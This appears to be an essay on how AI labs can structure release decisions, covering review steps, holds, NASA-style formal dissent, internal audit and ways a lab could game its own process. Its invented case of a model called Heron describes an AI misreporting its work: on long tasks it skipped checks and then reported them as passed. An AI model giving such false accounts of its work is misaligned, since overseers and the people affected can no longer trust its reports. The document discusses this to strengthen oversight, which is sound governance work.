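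A lab can reduce both problems by giving each reviewer a separate question and making one named person responsible for the final decision. If one reviewer is responsible for the hacking tests and another for the monitoring, neither can assume that a colleague has already done the work. They are also more likely to bring separate evidence, which matters because three reviewers who rely on the same evidence are little better than one.

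## What steps should a release decision go through?

A lab that gives each reviewer a separate question must also decide when the answers are due, who reads them and what happens if one answer is no. Experts agree on most of the steps. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI labs, universities and nonprofits about 50 possible lab practices, and 51 of them replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits of their models. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement.

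The consensus is less impressive than it looks because the researchers took some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and respondents from labs agreed more than academics did. Respondents also did not have to say which practices were worth delaying a launch for.

Leading labs have since adopted many of the popular practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and published safety policies, but adoption is uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 0% for oversight because it didn't mention a board risk committee or any other governing body.

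The survey also left open the order of the steps. The table gives one possible order, for a lab that releases a major model every few months. No lab is known to follow all of it.

| Step | Owner | Output | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the stopping criteria | Safety lead, with approval from the board's safety committee | Dated list of results that would stop the release | Before the first test of the finished model | Earlier models' results and incidents |
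| 2. Clear internal use | Head of security | Permit listing tasks, tools and monitoring | Before staff use the model | Tests on an isolated system |
| 3. Argue for and against release | One team writes the safety argument, another attacks it | The argument and a written rebuttal | Two weeks before launch; rebuttal within a week | Raw results, open to both teams |
| 4. Collect individual judgements | Company secretary | One form per reviewer | The day before the review meeting | The argument, the rebuttal and each reviewer's own checks |
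| 5. Record dissent | Company secretary | Named or anonymous objections, each with a reply | Within a day of the meeting | The objector's reasons |
| 6. Allow holds | Evaluation engineer on duty, safety lead or head of security | Notice with the concern and a test that could settle it | At any time before launch; ends after seven days unless renewed | At least one specific result |
| 7. Escalate | The people who disagree | Joint statement of agreed facts and opposing views | To the chief executive within two days | The file so far |
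| 8. Decide | Chief executive | Signed decision with reasons for rejecting any advice | Before the hold ends | The whole file |
| 9. Tell the board | Company secretary | The unedited file | At least three days before launch | The whole file, plus direct access to objectors |
| 10. Review the decision | Internal auditor | Comparison of forecasts with events | 90 days after launch or cancellation | Incidents, complaints and later tests |

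The safety lead can renew a hold once. After that, only the board's committee can renew it, so the safety lead can't turn a hold into a veto by renewing it indefinitely.

### Before anyone has seen the results

If a lab writes its stopping criteria after it has seen the results, it can nearly always find a standard that the model meets. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, although its advisers also weigh other evidence. Anthropic, however, stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

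That objection is fair, but it doesn't justify having no fixed criteria. The lab can treat the list as a minimum, so that new evidence can add a reason to stop but cannot remove one. If a criterion turns out to be foolish, the board's committee can lift it in writing.

Internal use comes before any launch, so it needs its own decision. If internal use had required a permit, the internal work on Astra that OpenAI paused in August 2026 could not have started until the stricter security controls were in place. The permit would also give outside reviewers something to inspect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks still largely ignored internal use.

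### Who should argue against the release?

Researchers who build a model want to release it, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. A second team that reports to a different manager and has the same access to the raw results should therefore look for flaws in the safety argument.

A lab should look for critics who already have doubts about a release before it appoints a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the release whatever they really think. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that people came up with more and better ideas after hearing from someone who really disagreed with them than after hearing from someone playing the part. An assigned critic is still probably better than none, since Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.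 Most of this research used short exercises in which dissenters weren't risking their careers, so it is weak evidence of how many real dissenters a lab would find.

Another method is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in a 2007 article. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. This needs no dissenter, and it lets loyal colleagues voice doubts without opposing the project. Supporters often claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the 1989 experiments they cite did not test whether people's explanations were right. The experiments found that people gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when told it had definitely happened. No one has shown that premortems prevent disasters, but a premortem is still worth doing because it takes only half an hour.

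Reviewers should do this alone, before they meet. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions with numerical answers. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. The pull towards agreement is probably stronger at a lab, where the chief executive may be in the room.

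Each reviewer should fill in a form estimating the chance that the lab will have to withdraw or restrict the model within six months, naming the most likely cause, and listing what they have personally checked. The lists show whether several confident reviewers have all read the same summary.

### How NASA handles dissent

Under NASA's governance policy (2023), an employee can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for substantive disagreements that deserve a decision by higher management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, lists remarks that don't qualify, such as "I can live with it".

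The dissenter has to ask for the dissent to go on record. Together, the two sides then write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations, and present them to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. A manager who overrules the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

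The joint statement is the part of NASA's process most worth copying. At Thiokol, the engineers and managers argued for hours about launching Challenger without agreeing on which flights counted as evidence. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says that preparing the statement makes the decision at the next level more efficient, even if the two sides don't settle anything.

In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) say that NASA's independent engineering and safety authorities should seek out people who disagree, try to settle the matter informally, and help them through the formal dissent process if that fails. They also warn of "churn", which arises when someone threatens to dissent but doesn't file, or when people keep fighting a decision after the manager has accepted the risk. They say the most common case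 is a strong disagreement that nobody has formally raised. A lab can limit churn by requiring an objector either to file the objection, with a hold on the release if the evidence supports one, or to let the release continue.

There is little independent evidence that dissent channels change decisions. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of US government agencies, found few public success stories. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate and resolve it. Agencies with mostly technical disputes tend to have the second kind, which a lab also needs.

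NASA's procedure depends on a named person who will present the case. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some researchers would understandably prefer to object anonymously. The company secretary could record an anonymous objection and require the safety lead to answer it in writing. But nobody could ask the objector follow-up questions, so a named objection will usually carry more weight.

When a decision puts human lives at risk, NASA requires those who would bear the risk, or their representatives, to formally agree to it. A lab cannot copy this rule because the public, unlike astronauts, cannot give formal agreement before a model launch. The chief executive's written reasons should therefore state who would suffer if the decision turned out to be wrong, and why it is acceptable to expose them to that risk.

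### An invented release

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model called Heron on day 15. Two months earlier, the board's safety committee approved a rule against releasing Heron if it misreported its own work in more than 2% of test tasks. Staff have had a permit to use the model for three weeks.

The people who wrote the safety argument submit it on day 1. Heron misreported its actions in 9 of 500 tasks, or 1.8%, so it passes.

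On day 2 the evaluation engineer on duty, who belongs to the attacking team, reads the nine transcripts. All nine come from the 60 longest tasks, where the rate is 15%. Heron typically skipped a check and then reported that the check had succeeded. The engineer imposes a seven-day hold and proposes testing Heron on 200 new long tasks. The head of security immediately stops staff from leaving Heron unattended on long jobs.

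By day 4, the attacking team has finished its rebuttal and five reviewers have handed in their forms. Three reviewers expect no serious trouble, while two expect customers to discover false reports within weeks. Meanwhile, 31 employees have signed a message asking for a delay, and 12 of them attached examples from their own work with Heron. The company secretary files the examples as evidence and records the number of signatures separately.

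The reviewers meet on day 5. The safety lead wants to postpone the whole release until the lab has retrained the model. The product lead replies that Heron passed the agreed test, that nine cases are very few, and that a warning to customers would be enough. In their joint statement, they accept the same figures but disagree about how often customers will set long tasks. This disagreement matters because the 2% limit assumed a particular mix of long and short tasks. If the true rate on long tasks were 11% and a third of customers' tasks were long, the overall rate would be nearly 4%.

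An outside reviewer already working inside the lab has been running the engineer's proposed test since day 2. On day 8, the reviewer reports 22 false accounts in 200 long tasks (11%) and says there was only time to test programming work.

On day 9, before the hold ends, the chief executive decides to release Heron with a limit on task length. The safety lead had advised postponing everything, and the chief executive rejects that advice in writing because Heron made no false reports in the 440 shorter tests, so the true rate on tasks like those is probably below 0.7%. The chief executive also rejects the product lead's warning label. A year earlier, the company's ethics council had advised that customers may accept a risk for themselves but not for others, such as patients whose records an AI agent handles.

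The board's committee receives the file the same day. On day 12 it questions the safety lead without the chief executive in the room. It allows the limited release but requires the lab to come back to it before lifting the limit. Engineers need another week and a half to build and test the limit, so Heron launches on day 22, a week late.

Without the engineer's hold, the lab would have launched on schedule with a model that met its criterion. The staff message alone would not have prevented the launch, but its 12 examples made it harder to dismiss the problem as one that only occurs in tests. The outside reviewer supplied a figure that neither side had produced. The ethics council settled whether a warning was enough, although it had never seen Heron. The board changed the chief executive's limit so that the chief executive cannot lift it alone.

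A real case would be less tidy. If the reviewer had found only one false report in 200, the chief executive could have ended the hold on day 9 and still launched on day 15. A lab that begins its review two weeks before launch can resolve some false alarms without delaying the launch.

### An internal auditor for the process

Someone has to check that these steps happen. Many banks and other large companies divide the work using the three lines model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies to AI. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is specialists who help and challenge those teams, such as a lab's safety team. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to the executives.

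*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why a board needs the third line as well as the second. A chief risk officer tells directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. In Heron's case, the auditor would check that the criterion was two months old, that the reviewers filled in their forms before they met, and that the board received the same file as the chief executive. The auditor would not estimate how often the model lies. The company secretary runs the procedure so that the auditor doesn't audit their own work.

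Gomez and colleagues argue that auditing release rules, escalation and overrides costs less and disrupts launches less than auditing the models themselves, and that the findings stay useful for longer. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it is plausible because a lab changes its committees less often than its models. They put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three of them. A short check of every release plus a longer annual audit would suit a lab better than an annual audit alone.

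They also found little evidence that existing checks covered how labs govern themselves. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide who will give the board assurance about risk management, but this need not be an internal auditor. Anthropic comes fairly close with a promise to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

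Schuett acknowledges that executives can capture auditors informally, that audits cause friction, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. The last problem is the least serious here, because an auditor can notice that a form is missing without understanding machine learning.

### How could a lab game the process?

An executive who wanted Heron out on day 15 could follow every rule and still defeat the purpose.

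The simplest way to undermine a review is to control when evidence arrives. If the 500 tests finish on day 14, nobody has time to read the transcripts. The lab can remove the temptation to delay results by postponing the launch by as much time as late results take from the review. But staff might then withhold a bad result until after the launch, so the testing system should automatically record when each test ran.

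Instead of dismissing a stubborn engineer, a chief executive can put an agreeable one on duty in launch week, which is harder to spot. The board should approve everyone who can impose a hold, and the lab should draw up the duty rota before it sets the launch date. Past review forms can also help identify reviewers who probably aren't assessing the risk properly, such as one who has put the chance of trouble at 1% for eight models in a row.

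A lab can also change what counts as dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, eight months after rating GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing.

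Both companies published their reasons, and the changes may well be improvements. But when a lab changes a definition just as its models approach the old threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. A new definition should therefore apply only from the next model onwards, and for one release the lab should report the result under both the old and new definitions.

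A lab can also avoid a full review by calling a release a minor update. Almost 14% of the experts in the 2023 survey disagreed that labs should treat significant updates like new models, making this one of the most disputed of the 50 practices. Their reluctance is understandable, because a full review of every small fix would be excessive. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so it would miss an update that made a model less honest but no more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra, a modest revision judging by its version number, did worse on honesty than its predecessor.

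NASA has a useful rule for such exceptions. Only the level of the organisation that set a requirement can waive it, unless it has formally delegated that power, and the next level up must hear of the request in time to overrule it. If a lab adopted this rule, its product team could propose that an update be treated as minor but could not make that decision. Every update, however small, should also go through a short, fixed set of behaviour tests.

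### Records an outsider could check

Outsiders don't need to see the dangerous details to judge whether a lab follows its procedure. Anthropic already publishes the past versions of its safety policy, some of them with the changes marked. A lab could do the same for its decisions by publishing the following after each release or cancellation:

- the stopping criteria, the date the board's committee approved them, and every later change
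- the dates of first internal use, final tests, decision, notice to the board and launch
- the number of holds, the role of the person who imposed each one, how long it lasted and whether further review confirmed the concern
- the number of named and anonymous objections, and how many changed the decision
- the reasons for each rejected recommendation, with an outside reviewer's opinion on whether any redactions matter
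- every update that skipped the full review, and who allowed it
- the 90-day review, with the reviewers' original forecasts beside what happened
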